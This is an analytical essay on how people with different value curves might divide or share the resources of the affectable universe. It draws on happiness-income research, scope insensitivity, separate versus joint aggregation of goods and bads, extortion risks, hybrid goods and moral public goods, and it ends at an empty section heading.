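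Suppose a wetland matters equally to rich and poor, and the rich pay more only because money matters less to them. If ε were 1.5, ten times the income would multiply the payment by about 32. A fourfold increase implies an ε of about 0.6, at which a 1 percent share is worth only 16 percent of the whole. Rich people may also care less about wetlands, or find it easier to replace what wetlands provide. Still, people would lose almost nothing by sharing at some plausible values of ε, and most of what they could have had at others.

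### Income and happiness

In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000. Their study, *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that asked people yes-or-no questions about their feelings the day before.

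The researcher Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in 2021. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment. Across 1.7 million reports, average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, well past $200,000.

The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) and found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against log income fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it. At the 30th percentile the slope barely changed, and at the 85th it became steeper. The yes-or-no questions had not detected the continued rise among happier people because most people gave the happiest possible answer, so contented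 and delighted people scored the same.

Even the plateau among unhappy people is in doubt. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the joint analysis took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study and let happiness jump at that income. When he estimated the curve freely, a bent line did not fit clearly better than a straight one, and the data included too few people above $200,000 to tell which was right.

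Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, required the curve to be continuous. Average happiness then kept rising beyond both $100,000 and $200,000. The best-fitting break was at $500,000, but only one income bracket lies above it, so the data can't show whether happiness there rises, falls or stays level.

The evidence on still richer people is about satisfaction with life rather than momentary feelings. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* describes a study in which Killingsworth compared his sample with millionaires from around the world and members of the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans. The wealthy groups averaged close to 6 on a 7-point scale, while people with low incomes averaged just above 4. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people with middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people with middle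 and low incomes. The comparison doesn't show that money caused the difference.

*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites work on the American Time Use Survey that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues found a small relationship. On a 100-point scale, median happiness was about five points higher at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000.

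Five points for a seventeenfold rise in income is about four points per tenfold rise. Going from one star to all 10²² stars in the affectable universe is 22 tenfold rises, which would add about 90 points. Most people already score above the midpoint, so the scale has no room for that. Either the straight line bends somewhere or the scale stops measuring what it measures now, and no data on incomes can show where.

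Richer people may also feel better partly because others are poorer. *Economic development and emotional well-being* describes the economist Richard Easterlin's observation that average life satisfaction in the United States showed no clear upward trend despite substantial economic growth. One proposed explanation is that people compare themselves with those around them. If so, some of the benefit of a higher income would disappear if everyone's income rose together, and having a larger cosmos to divide would not restore it.

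A more basic difficulty is that happiness is not the same as what a person values. A total utilitarian's happiness might level off at $100,000, or at one star, even if he still valued a second galaxy of happy people as much as the first. Happiness ratings collected by phone would not distinguish him from an equally content person who wanted nothing more.

### Birds and wilderness

Surveys about public causes come closer to measuring what people value for its own sake. *Scope Insensitivity* describes an experiment in which researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88. In another study, residents of four western American states would pay only 28 percent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas there than to protect one.

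Taken literally, these answers describe extremely satiable values. Saving 1 percent of the 200,000 birds would be worth 91 percent as much as saving them all. But someone with these values would choose to save 2,000 birds for certain over a 90 percent chance of saving 200,000, which is hard to believe of anyone who cares about birds.

A better explanation, from Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, is that the dollar figures express how strongly people feel about an issue, not how much they would trade for it. A person who pictures one exhausted bird soaked in oil has much the same feeling however many birds are at stake. Each group also saw only one number, so nobody in the experiment judged that 200,000 birds were worth barely more than 2,000.

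Economists still argue about how general the effect is. Critics of these surveys had claimed that few tests on separate groups existed beyond those by Kahneman and by researchers working for the oil company Exxon, but *Contingent Valuation Surveys* counts more than 30. Even a perfectly designed survey about birds would not show whether people's concern for happy strangers levels off after one planet, after one galaxy, or not at all.

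### Which wants take over

People's present spending also depends on what is available to buy. Nobody can yet pay for a thousand extra years of life, and once people can, some may find wants that don't weaken at all, however much they spend on them. This matters because, as Forethought argues, people who deliberately decide how to use a vast fortune will spend most of it on whichever wants weaken most slowly.

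A small calculation shows how this changes what a person gives up by sharing. Suppose she gets a total value of √*x* + 0.025*y* from spending *x* dollars on her own comfort and *y* dollars on something else. Forethought used this function in its 2026 essay on moral public goods. The next dollar of comfort adds about 1/(2√*x*). Once she has spent $400 on comfort, this falls to 0.025, the same as a dollar spent on the other want adds, so she spends every dollar after that on the other want.

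| Budget | Spent on comfort | Spent on the other want | Value of 1% of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| $1,000 | 40% | 60% | 9% |
| $10,000 | 4% | 96% | 3.8% |
| $1 million | 0.04% | 99.96% | 1.04% |

Her values are the same in every row, but sharing costs more as the amount to share grows. With $400 at stake, she values resources by their square root, and with $1 million, she values them almost exactly linearly.

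Forethought's doubt that the winning want will be altruistic applies even to people who care a great deal about others. Suppose someone values blissful copies of herself at 0.025 per dollar and happy strangers at 0.024. She cares about the strangers 96 percent as much as about the copies, but because both wants are linear, she spends everything left over after her own comfort on the copies.

People may also spend the same money on their ideologies, which they may not want to examine. Forethought imagines someone buying a partner a birthday present. He might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection he would see no good reason to favour his partner over a stranger, but he would probably still buy the present. Someone who owned a galaxy could be just as unwilling to act on conclusions she would reach only after long reflection.

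Present-day charity offers little reason for optimism either. Billionaires give about 6 percent of what their fortunes could earn. Across people generally, Forethought notes, wealth is only very weakly correlated with the share that goes to charity, and within rich countries the correlation may even be negative.

The 2026 essay considers a different model, in which people spend fixed fractions of their resources on each kind of want, whatever the price. As evidence, it notes that after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar, people very rarely move money to them. The same pattern would arise if a person had a selfish part and an altruistic part that had bargained over how to divide her budget.

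A logarithmic formula produces this behaviour. If her value is 0.94 ln *x* + 0.06 ln *y*, she spends 94 percent on herself and 6 percent on others at every level of wealth. If helping others becomes a hundred times cheaper, the same 6 percent buys a hundred times as much help. The extra help adds the same amount to her total value however she divides her money, so she has no reason to change the division.

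The two models have opposite implications for sharing. In the first, great wealth makes a person resource-hungry. In the second, both her wants are logarithmic, so she loses the same amount of value whenever her resources are cut to 1 percent, however large they were, and that loss is a small part of the value a cosmic fortune would bring her. The evidence on giving fits the second model's fixed spending fractions better, but it covers only what money can buy today. A person whose spending fractions look fixed now might still have a linear want that she has never had the wealth or technology to pursue.

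### How the mix could change over time

Even if nobody's wants changed, resources could move to people with different wants. Someone who cares as much about the distant future as about the present has more reason to save, and Forethought suggests altruists might also have more children for the same reason.

Suppose patient people own 1 percent of all wealth and reinvest everything at 5 percent a year, while everyone else spends enough that their wealth grows at only 3 percent. The patient group would own half of all wealth after about 240 years and 99 percent after about 480. But patient people can have any aim, such as spreading a faith or building monuments, and Forethought notes that it may even be right to discount the future.

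Trade could have a similar effect much sooner. Forethought expects satiable people to sell most of their claims to people with linear values, through trades over risk like the one described earlier. A poll that counts everyone equally would then understate how resource-hungry the owners of the cosmos are.

It is uncertain who those owners would be. At present, the few people with linear, cosmic-scale values are unusually likely to be altruists. But wealth, or long reflection with the help of superintelligent AI, could bring out linear wants in many other people. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear values as among people in general. If one person in 100 were an altruist, about one in ten of the people competing for the galaxies would be too.

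What people ask for also depends on when they bargain. The woman who wanted stars for her own comfort valued each galaxy of happy strangers at only a trillionth of that comfort. Suppose she and a neighbour whose value is linear must agree on how to divide the affectable universe, or neither gets any of it. They use the mathematician John Nash's rule, which picks the division that maximizes the product of their gains.

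If she starts with nothing, her first few stars are worth so much to her that the rule gives her only about 51 stars and the neighbour the rest, nearly 10²². If she already has all the comfort she wants, she gains only from there being more happy strangers, and she values each additional one equally. The rule then gives her and the neighbour half each, or 10 billion galaxies.

The delay raises the total value she gets by only about 1 percent, because the strangers matter so little to her, but the neighbour loses half of what he wanted. People with linear values therefore have a strong reason to settle terms while everyone else is still poor, and the others have little to gain by waiting. The numbers depend on the two sides having equal standing and on what happens without a deal, but her share can grow from 51 stars to half the universe without any change in her values.

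All these shifts take time, and an early, irreversible decision would stop them. In the savings example, the patient group would still own only about 1.5 percent of all wealth after 20 years. If people permanently divided the galaxies at that point, patience would hardly affect who owned them, and the terms would reflect what people wanted before they knew what they would do with a fortune.

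## When bads are counted apart from goods

Someone whose ideal fits around one star can let other people take the remaining galaxies without losing anything only if she can disregard what they do there. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many people with modest wants could not disregard it. Even if very little good would nearly satisfy such a person, very little misery, anywhere, may be enough to destroy most of what she values, depending on how she weighs good things against bad ones.

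### Two ways to subtract

Take a value with a ceiling so low that one star system, put to good use, achieves half of all possible value. Let *g* be the amount of good and *b* the amount of bad, both measured in star systems. This curve fits:

*v*(*x*) = 1 − 2^(−*x*) for goods, and *v*(−*x*) = −*v*(*x*) for bads.

Each additional star system of goods halves the remaining distance to the ceiling at 1. This is the exponential curve with *k* of about 7 × 10²¹. Bads follow the same curve downwards, towards a floor at −1.

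Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the curve to the difference, giving *v*(*g* − *b*). Separate aggregation applies the curve to each and adds the results, giving *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*). MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a future with 10 units of goods and 1 of bads to one with 5 units of goods and no bads.

| Future | Joint aggregation | Separate aggregation |
|---|---|---|
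| 10 goods, 1 bad | *v*(9) = 0.998 | *v*(10) + *v*(−1) = 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 |
| 5 goods, no bads | *v*(5) = 0.969 | *v*(5) = 0.969 |

The two methods rank the futures in opposite orders. Under joint aggregation, the unit of bads cancels the tenth unit of goods, which added only 0.001 of value. Under separate aggregation, it counts as the first unit of bads, which has more weight than any later one. A total utilitarian gets 9 and 5 by either method, so the choice of method matters only to people whose value curve is not a straight line.

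MacAskill and Moorhouse find separate aggregation more natural. Under joint aggregation, adding a whole star system of misery to a hundred happy ones loses less than 10⁻³⁰ of the ceiling on value. But people who think extra happiness eventually stops mattering rarely think misery stops mattering because most people are happy.

### One star in 10²²

Suppose a civilisation settles all 10²² stars of the affectable universe and uses them well, except for one star system's worth of resources that produces misery. The goods are worth almost exactly 1, and the bads are worth −0.5, because one star system takes the curve halfway to its floor. The total is therefore just under half of what the civilisation could have achieved, though only one part in 10²² of its resources produced misery. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths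 of a cent.

A hundred billion miserable lives would have the same effect if they were scattered among the 10³³ people that all those stars could support. Two star systems' worth of bads would leave a quarter of the value, and ten would leave a thousandth.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree on other curves. The table is based on the assumptions that goods and bads follow the same curve and that resources used for bads would otherwise have produced goods.

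| Curve | Share that achieves half of all value | Share used for bads that destroys half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 25% |
| Square root | 25% | 17% |
| Exponential, *k* = 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Logarithmic, *K* = 10¹⁰ | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Exponential, *k* = 7 × 10²¹ | one star | one star |

Under separate aggregation, the people who are easiest to satisfy are also the easiest to disappoint. A ruined galaxy would matter very little to a total utilitarian, but someone who could be half satisfied by one star could lose nearly everything they value because of it.

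Growth can make things worse even if the proportion of misery stays the same, just as it can when only the value of happiness has a limit. If one part in a million of a society's resources always goes wrong, the society does best with about 20 stars. At a million stars it achieves half of the possible value, and once it fills a galaxy it achieves almost none.

### Tipping points and floors

Joint aggregation avoids this sensitivity, but it has a fault that MacAskill and Moorhouse call "scale tipping". If a million galaxies full of goods exactly cancel a million full of bads, the net amount is zero, so this future is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star raises its value to 0.5, half of the best possible. Adding ten raises it to 0.999. It seems strange that such a small change, in a world with 10¹⁸ other star systems, could turn a worthless future into an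 excellent one.

The jump follows from the low ceiling. If only the net balance counts, and one good star system achieves half of all value in an otherwise empty universe, then it achieves just as much in a universe where everything else cancels out.

Both methods also face a problem if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose a world already contains a hundred star systems of pure misery. Under separate aggregation, adding a million more would lower its value by less than 10⁻³⁰, while adding a single happy person, one hundred-billionth of a star system's population, would raise it by about 7 × 10⁻¹². Someone with this view should therefore accept the million extra star systems of misery to create that one person.

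Under joint aggregation, the same world is worth almost exactly −1. A gamble might either fill every galaxy with misery or create just enough happiness to cancel the existing misery. At even odds, this gamble is worth −0.5, so it is an improvement, and it would still be one if the chance of creating that happiness were one in a billion.

Setting the floor closer to zero than the ceiling is makes the problem worse. If the floor is at −0.5, the value of a world that keeps adding a thousand units of bads for every unit of goods first falls almost to −0.5. It then rises to about +0.5, because more bads barely lower it while more goods still raise it.

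If a person instead lets bads count without limit, a small risk of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. Suppose the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of three views. Near-term extinction would then be better than taking more than about a one in 10,000 chance of the worst future, even if the best future were otherwise certain.

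The one exception they allow is that extinction would not help if aliens settled the same galaxies and were more likely to fill them with misery. MacAskill estimates that if all life on Earth died out, there is around a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. If only humans and a few other species died out, he thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation.

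### Fussy and easygoing views

Forethought calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. It classifies moral views by how likely such a future is, by each view's standards, if humanity survives but people try no harder than today to bring about the very best outcomes. A view is "fussy" if mostly great futures are very unlikely by its standards, for example below 1 percent, and "easygoing" to the extent that they are likely.

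| View | Verdict | What a mostly great future requires |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no ceiling | Fussy | Most of the galaxies, used in nearly the best way |
| Ceiling on the value of the whole universe | Fussy | Much the same, since the curve is nearly straight in practice |
| Very high ceiling on the difference humanity makes | Fussy | Much the same |
| Low ceiling on that difference, separate aggregation | Fussy | About one good star system, and almost no bads anywhere |
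| Low ceiling on that difference, joint aggregation | Easygoing | About one star system more good than bad |

An easygoing person can also tolerate a lot of waste. If only one star system in a billion turned out well and the rest were worth nothing, 10²² stars would still include ten trillion good ones. If value is linear in resources, the same future would achieve a billionth of what was possible.

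A view can be fussy without being resource-hungry. A total utilitarian and a separate aggregator with a low ceiling both count as fussy, but the total utilitarian wants galaxies, while the separate aggregator wants other people to behave well. They could easily agree on a division that two total utilitarians would dispute.

The classification also leaves out values that keep growing but ever more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse set them aside as less plausible and fussier than values with a low ceiling, because they face most of the problems of bounded views and can still favour extreme gambles. But someone with the logarithmic curve would give up most of the universe for fairly little in return, so anyone who finds such values more plausible than MacAskill and Moorhouse do will expect more people to be easy to share the universe with.

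### Objections to the verdict

A reader of the summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* called separate aggregation implausible because it is hard to say what the units are. Goods and bads could be moments, whole lives or even galaxies, and the choice can greatly affect a future's value. Imagine 10³³ people whose century-long lives are wonderful apart from one hour of bad headache each. If the units are lives, this future contains no bads and reaches the ceiling. If the units are moments, and a bad hour counts as much as a good one, the headaches amount to about 10¹⁶ star systems' worth of bads, which cancels practically all the value.

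The reader proposed multiplying average welfare by a concave function of population size, without this dampening when welfare is negative. This version of the variable value view removes the tipping point. In the example with two million galaxies, one extra utopia raises average welfare only slightly above zero, so the total stays close to zero. One miserable star system among 10²² also hardly changes the average.

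One author granted that this avoids scale tipping but listed three remaining problems. The ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes, because otherwise the view is linear in practice. The view violates separability. It also probably makes near-term extinction look very good, since negative totals have no floor. The reader accepted all three problems and cited them among the reasons for favouring the total view. The exchange therefore weakens one argument against easygoing views without showing that any such view is plausible.

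Forethought's second argument for fussiness treats the value of a future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a single low score can ruin an otherwise excellent future. If there are five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future achieves about 3 percent of the maximum. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a product of positive numbers can't be negative, yet humanity could easily create a future worse than nothing, for example by spreading suffering wildlife across the universe.

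Moorhouse replied to a similar complaint in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. He said the essays left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that he didn't think they were unimportant or very unlikely. He also warned against reading a tiny percentage as a sign of a bleak future, since a common-sense utopia could be far better than today's world and still achieve only a minute fraction of what is possible.

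Other critics doubt that goods and bads can be traded off at all. *Critique of MacAskill's Is It Good to Make Happy People* criticizes MacAskill's earlier book for not addressing whether any goods can outweigh extreme suffering. If none can, no number of happy galaxies would make up for one person's torture, and almost every large future would count as a failure.

### A split with rules attached

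A separate aggregator who shares gives up what she could have built in the other galaxies and has to accept whatever their new owners do there. The next table compares several divisions. It assumes that she creates no bads with her own share and places no value on the goods her neighbours create. It also assumes that the neighbours devote one part in a million of their resources to things she considers terrible unless a ban prevents it and, for simplicity, that the ban works perfectly.

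| Her terms | Linear | Low ceiling, joint | Low ceiling, separate, with a floor | Low ceiling, separate, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything, no rules | 50% | 100% | 0% | Far below zero |
| 1% of everything, no rules | 1% | 100% | 0% | Far below zero |
| 1% of everything, worst uses banned | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten stars, worst uses banned | Almost nothing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

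A separate aggregator should prefer having ten stars with a ban in place to having half the universe without one. A neighbour with linear values might gladly agree to this. If he has no special attachment to the banned uses, he can use those resources for something else and lose at most a millionth of his value. If he is a total utilitarian, he would want to avoid most of the misery the ban would prevent anyway.

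The joint aggregator in the table can ignore the rules only because the neighbours do so little harm. If they used more than about 1 percent of their resources for bads, the harm would outweigh everything good in her 1 percent share, and she would end up near the floor.

The neighbour loses a lot from a ban on something he values highly. If the ban rules out his best use of resources and the next best is a third as good, he loses two thirds of what his galaxies could have been worth. She could offer him her own galaxies in return, but she has only 1 percent of the universe to give, so she can compensate him only for a ban that reduces the value of his galaxies by about 1 percent.

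People also disagree about what the worst uses are. Forethought notes that on some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, settling other star systems could itself be a catastrophe, and the best outcome might be to leave most of the cosmos as a nature reserve. On most religious views, a world where most people follow the wrong faith has already lost a great deal. Most parties might give up almost nothing under a rule against torture, but they could lose nearly everything under a rule against settlement or false worship.

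The value of a ban also depends on how strictly the parties can enforce it. With a 1 percent share and no rules, she faces about 10¹⁶ star systems' worth of bads. A ban that stopped 99.99 percent of them would leave 10¹². If her value has a floor, she would still be at it, so she has no reason to give up even one star for the ban. Without a floor, the ban makes her neighbours' conduct 10,000 times less bad, and she should give up a great deal for it. Someone with a floor gains noticeably only from a ban that leaves no more than a few star systems' worth of misery in the whole affectable universe. If no ban can do that, she might ask her neighbours to leave their galaxies empty, but a linear neighbour would refuse.

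All this assumes that she cares about the difference humanity makes, with the neighbours counted as part of humanity. If she counted only what she herself brings about, she could disregard misery she had no power to prevent.

### Threats

Caring about bads also exposes a person to extortion. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. In an ordinary trade, both sides expect to gain. Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob likes, but Forethought considers this less worrying because she can usually put more pressure on him, without giving up any more herself, by threatening a specific harm.

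Separate aggregation with a low ceiling makes someone extremely vulnerable to threats. Suppose she owns 1 percent of the universe and is threatened with one star system's worth of bads. She would end up with a value of 0.5 if the threat were carried out, but 0.75 if she prevented it by handing over everything except two stars. A total utilitarian in her place would give up only about one star. She could try to deter threats by never giving in, but she would lose a lot if someone tested her.

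The damage from carried-out threats depends on how heavily bads weigh against goods. Suppose such threats use up 1 percent of all resources and the rest goes to the best possible ends. If bads and goods weigh equally, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the future loses only 2 percent of its value. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, the future is worse than nothing. Allowing for moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods, in which case the future would keep between 89 and 95 percent of its value.

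Forethought considers what trade could achieve if people carry out threats with a small but meaningful fraction of resources. In that case, a mostly great future is likely only on views that count goods and bads together and put a ceiling on total value, and only if bads don't weigh very heavily. On views that count goods and bads separately, the future is worth nothing at best if the floor is at least as far from zero as the ceiling, and probably worse than nothing if there is no floor. Prospects are also poor on linear views, unless other people happen to want similar things.

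The essay concludes that, if people can prevent threats, trade fails to produce a mostly great future only on linear views. This is hard to reconcile with the result about one star in 10²². Threats are only one source of misery, and misery from accidents, neglect or private cruelty would be just as bad to someone who counts bads separately from goods. The conclusion holds for her only if trade also removes nearly all of that misery. Bans that require few resources might greatly reduce it, but reducing it to one part in 10²² is a far stricter requirement.

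Preventing threats is itself difficult. Many legal systems already criminalize threats to commit violent crimes, and may release people from contracts they signed under duress. But they allow milder forms of pressure, such as telling a friend you will be visibly sad unless they give you money. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that nobody can objectively separate harmful threats from acceptable pressure, and they doubt that all parties would accept and keep to a system that reliably ruled out harmful threats. They still think it is worth trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires considerable sacrifices.

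The same difficulty affects payments for good behaviour. If a separate aggregator pays a neighbour to give up a cruel practice he would otherwise have continued, both gain. If he planned the cruelty only because he expected her to pay, he has extorted her, though the contract may look the same. An offer to pay for restraint could therefore encourage the conduct it was meant to stop. This risk is smaller if the original division of the galaxies bans the worst uses, because her neighbours then have no right to commit cruelty and so cannot charge her for giving it up.

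## Bargains among resource-hungry values, from 2020

Someone who wants one star can easily make a deal with someone who wants every galaxy. A deal is harder between two people who both want every galaxy, because any galaxy one gains, the other loses. If they also agree about places, dates and risks, they can both gain only by changing what they do with their galaxies. They could find a use they both value highly, or give up private projects and use the resources for something they both value a little.

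### Hybrid goods

Suppose a hedonist cares only about bliss, another person cares only about wisdom, and each owns half of the affectable universe. If she fills her half with beings who are blissful but not wise, and he fills his with beings who are wise but not blissful, each gets 50 percent of the value they could get from the whole universe. In an example from Forethought, two such people instead agree to create a shared society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If that society is 90 percent as good as the ideal on each view, both people get 90 percent.

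Forethought calls this kind of use a "hybrid good", and calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Since nobody can get more than 100 percent, two people who start with 50 percent each can at most double what they have. A hundredfold gain for everyone would require at least a hundred people with equal shares and a single good that was nearly ideal according to all their views. Forethought doubts that such a good usually exists.

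In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that a hybrid has to be more than 50 percent as good as the ideal on both views. That holds only if two people with equal shares use the hybrid everywhere. Suppose a hybrid is worth 90 percent of the ideal to her and 30 percent to him. If they use it in 60 percent of the galaxies and he uses the other 40 percent for wisdom alone, she gets 54 percent of her ideal and he gets 58 percent of his. With linear values, some mix benefits both whenever the hybrid's two percentages add up to more than 100.

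The same rule applies to unequal shares. If he owns 99 percent of the galaxies, she owns 1 percent, and a hybrid is worth 80 percent to each of them, they could use the hybrid in 3 percent of the galaxies and leave the rest to him. His value rises from 99 to 99.4 percent, and hers from 1 to 2.4 percent.

Whether a good hybrid exists depends on how much of one aim people must give up to get some of the other. Treutlein (2023) notes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that if this trade-off is smooth, someone who has pursued only her own aim can start to help another person while giving up almost none of her own aim. Let *b* be the fraction of possible bliss that a society achieves, and *w* the fraction of possible wisdom. The table compares two trade-offs.

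| Possible societies | Wisdom gained by giving up 1% of bliss | Balanced society |
|---|---|---|
| *b*² + *w*² = 1 | 14% | 71% of each |
| √*b* + √*w* = 1 | 0.0025% | 25% of each |

The balanced society is much better for both people than separate halves under the first trade-off, but much worse under the second, in which case each should keep their half and use it as they like.

MacAskill expects cosmic-scale trade-offs to look more like the second row. His example is two utilitarians who disagree about what happiness is. He guesses that each considers the very best lives far better than lives that are only slightly different, so a compromise life would satisfy neither. If each considers the other's favourite life a tenth as good as their own, each already gets 55 percent without a deal. A hybrid life used everywhere would have to beat that, and even a perfect one could no longer double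 what they have.

People with similar views can therefore have less to gain from bargaining with each other than people with different ones. Forethought imagines that Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Nobody can worship both gods exclusively, but people could worship Annie's god on a planet whose forests Claudia would admire.

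### Goods that everyone values a little

The other kind of deal comes from an old argument about charity. Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. People might all be willing to give if everyone else did, but give less without that assurance. He thought public pressure could solve this problem in small communities, but much less easily in large, impersonal ones. Although he generally opposed government programmes, he accepted the argument as a reason for the state to relieve poverty.

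Christiano (2020) illustrated the problem in *Moral public goods* with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant, and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. Everyone's welfare is logarithmic in income, so a dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so to him a dollar given away is worth a hundredth as much as a dollar kept.

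A noble who refuses to donate will still vote for a tax on all the nobles, because the peasants receive $1,000 for each dollar it costs him. He values that $1,000 at ten times what he loses. Christiano was replying to David Friedman, who had argued that if almost everyone wants to feed the hungry, some kind person will do it without the state.

The nobles have diminishing returns to income, but in February 2026 Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor applied the idea to people with linear values, in Forethought's essay on moral public goods. In their first example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person can fill it with copies of himself or with a shared good, such as flourishing civilisations. He values his own copies 1,000 times as much as the shared good, and places almost no value on anyone else's copies.

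If a galaxy of his own copies is worth 1 unit to him, acting alone gets him 1 unit. If everyone produces the shared good instead, there will be a million galaxies of it. Each is worth 0.001 units to him, so he gets 1,000 units.

This works because, under the rule for hybrid goods, a shared good doesn't have to be close to anyone's ideal if enough people value it a little. Here the shared good is worth only 0.1 percent of the ideal to each person. For two people that adds up to 0.2 percent, far short of the 100 percent needed for a deal, but for a million people it adds up to 100,000 percent.

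### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

The second example adds ordinary comforts. Each person's total value is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + 5 × 10⁻¹²*g*,

where *x* is the money spent on that person's comfort, *y* is the money spent on copies of that person, and *g* is everyone's total spending on the shared good. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

| Who decides | Comfort | Copies | Shared good |
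|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The first two terms are the earlier formula for comfort and one other want, so the ruler again stops buying comfort at $400. He spends the rest on copies, because a dollar of the shared good adds only 5 × 10⁻¹², one five-billionth of what a dollar of copies adds.

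If 10 billion people divide the money equally, each has $10,000. When they act separately, each faces the same choice as the ruler, and spends $400 on comfort and $9,600 on copies. When they act together, each dollar one person gives to the shared good comes with a dollar from every other person. Giving a dollar therefore adds 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, twice as much as spending it on copies. Each person now spends only $100 on comfort, the point at which the next dollar of comfort also adds 0.05, and gives the other $9,900 to the shared good.

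Acting together raises each person's value from 260 to 505. The gain is less than twofold because the shared good becomes worth funding at 5 billion people, and 10 billion is only twice that. Forethought thinks people might well value private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared goods, and considers ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

Once a group is large enough, its members' generosity matters much less. If everyone in the example cared a hundred times more about the shared good, spending on it would rise only from 99 percent of the total to almost 100. The nature of the shared good matters far more, because nearly all the money goes to it.

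Inequality can make the bargain fail. Suppose the plan asks everyone to put in all their wealth and fails if anyone refuses. A pool of $100 trillion would be worth 500 to each person, about as much as $20,000 spent on copies. Anyone with much more than $20,000, which is twice the average, would do better to refuse, so the plan would have to ask richer people for a smaller fraction of their wealth. Someone who owned half of everything could at most double the spending on the shared good by joining, so they would contribute very little. This is why Forethought argues for spreading power widely.

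### Free riders

Even if everyone has the same wealth, each person has a reason to cheat. In the example with a million galaxies, someone who fills his own galaxy with copies while the others keep their word gets 1,000.999 units instead of 1,000. He gains by cheating no matter what the others do, but if everyone cheats, each gets only 1 unit.

An assurance contract is meant to prevent this by taking effect only if enough people sign. If everyone has to sign, one stubborn or misjudged person can block it. If 90 percent is enough, a person's signature matters only when the contract is exactly one signature short. If it is further short, signing achieves nothing, and if enough others have signed, the signer gives money that the contract didn't need.

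Forethought modelled 1,000 people who each value a dollar of the shared good at 1 percent of a dollar spent on themselves. If 900 of them sign a contract, each signatory pays $1, and everyone gets a benefit worth $9. In the equilibrium where everyone signs with the same probability, that probability is about 89.5 percent, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time.

Larger groups do better if each person still values the shared good as much, because the total benefit grows with the number of people. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.1 percent, the contract has a 99 percent chance of success. If they value it at 0.001 percent, the chance is well below 1 percent, even though each signatory would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900.

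Paying signatories a small bonus if the contract fails makes signing slightly more attractive, but people can still hope that others will pay instead. "Quadratic funding" attracts donors by matching their gifts, so somebody has to supply the matching money. Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by economists Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Takehiko Yamato that certain types of one-round voluntary scheme can't guarantee that everyone contributes to a good they can't be excluded from. Schemes with several rounds might do better, but Forethought has spent less time on them.

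Advanced technology could make the problem worse. Suppose people can edit their own values and know that someone will soon offer a contract to everyone who cares about the shared good. A person could remove his concern for the good so that the organiser leaves him out and the others pay for it. If everyone does this, nobody is left to fund it. The organiser could promise in advance to include everyone who ever cared about the good, so that the contract would fail if someone who had edited his values refused it. But then each side has a reason to commit itself before the other does.

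Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor conclude that taxation is the best method now available. A voter can support a tax he would never pay voluntarily, because it binds everyone else too. They favour widely shared power under one government or a few, since millions of independent states would face the same temptation to free-ride as individuals do. Social pressure might work within communities of hundreds or thousands, which is close to what Friedman thought.

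Taxes also take money from people who don't value what the government buys. Friedman worried that a majority might stop taxing itself to help a poor minority and start taxing an unwilling minority for its own benefit. The only safeguard he could suggest was the voters' self-restraint. Distance would also make a tax on galaxies hard to enforce.

### Cooperation without contact

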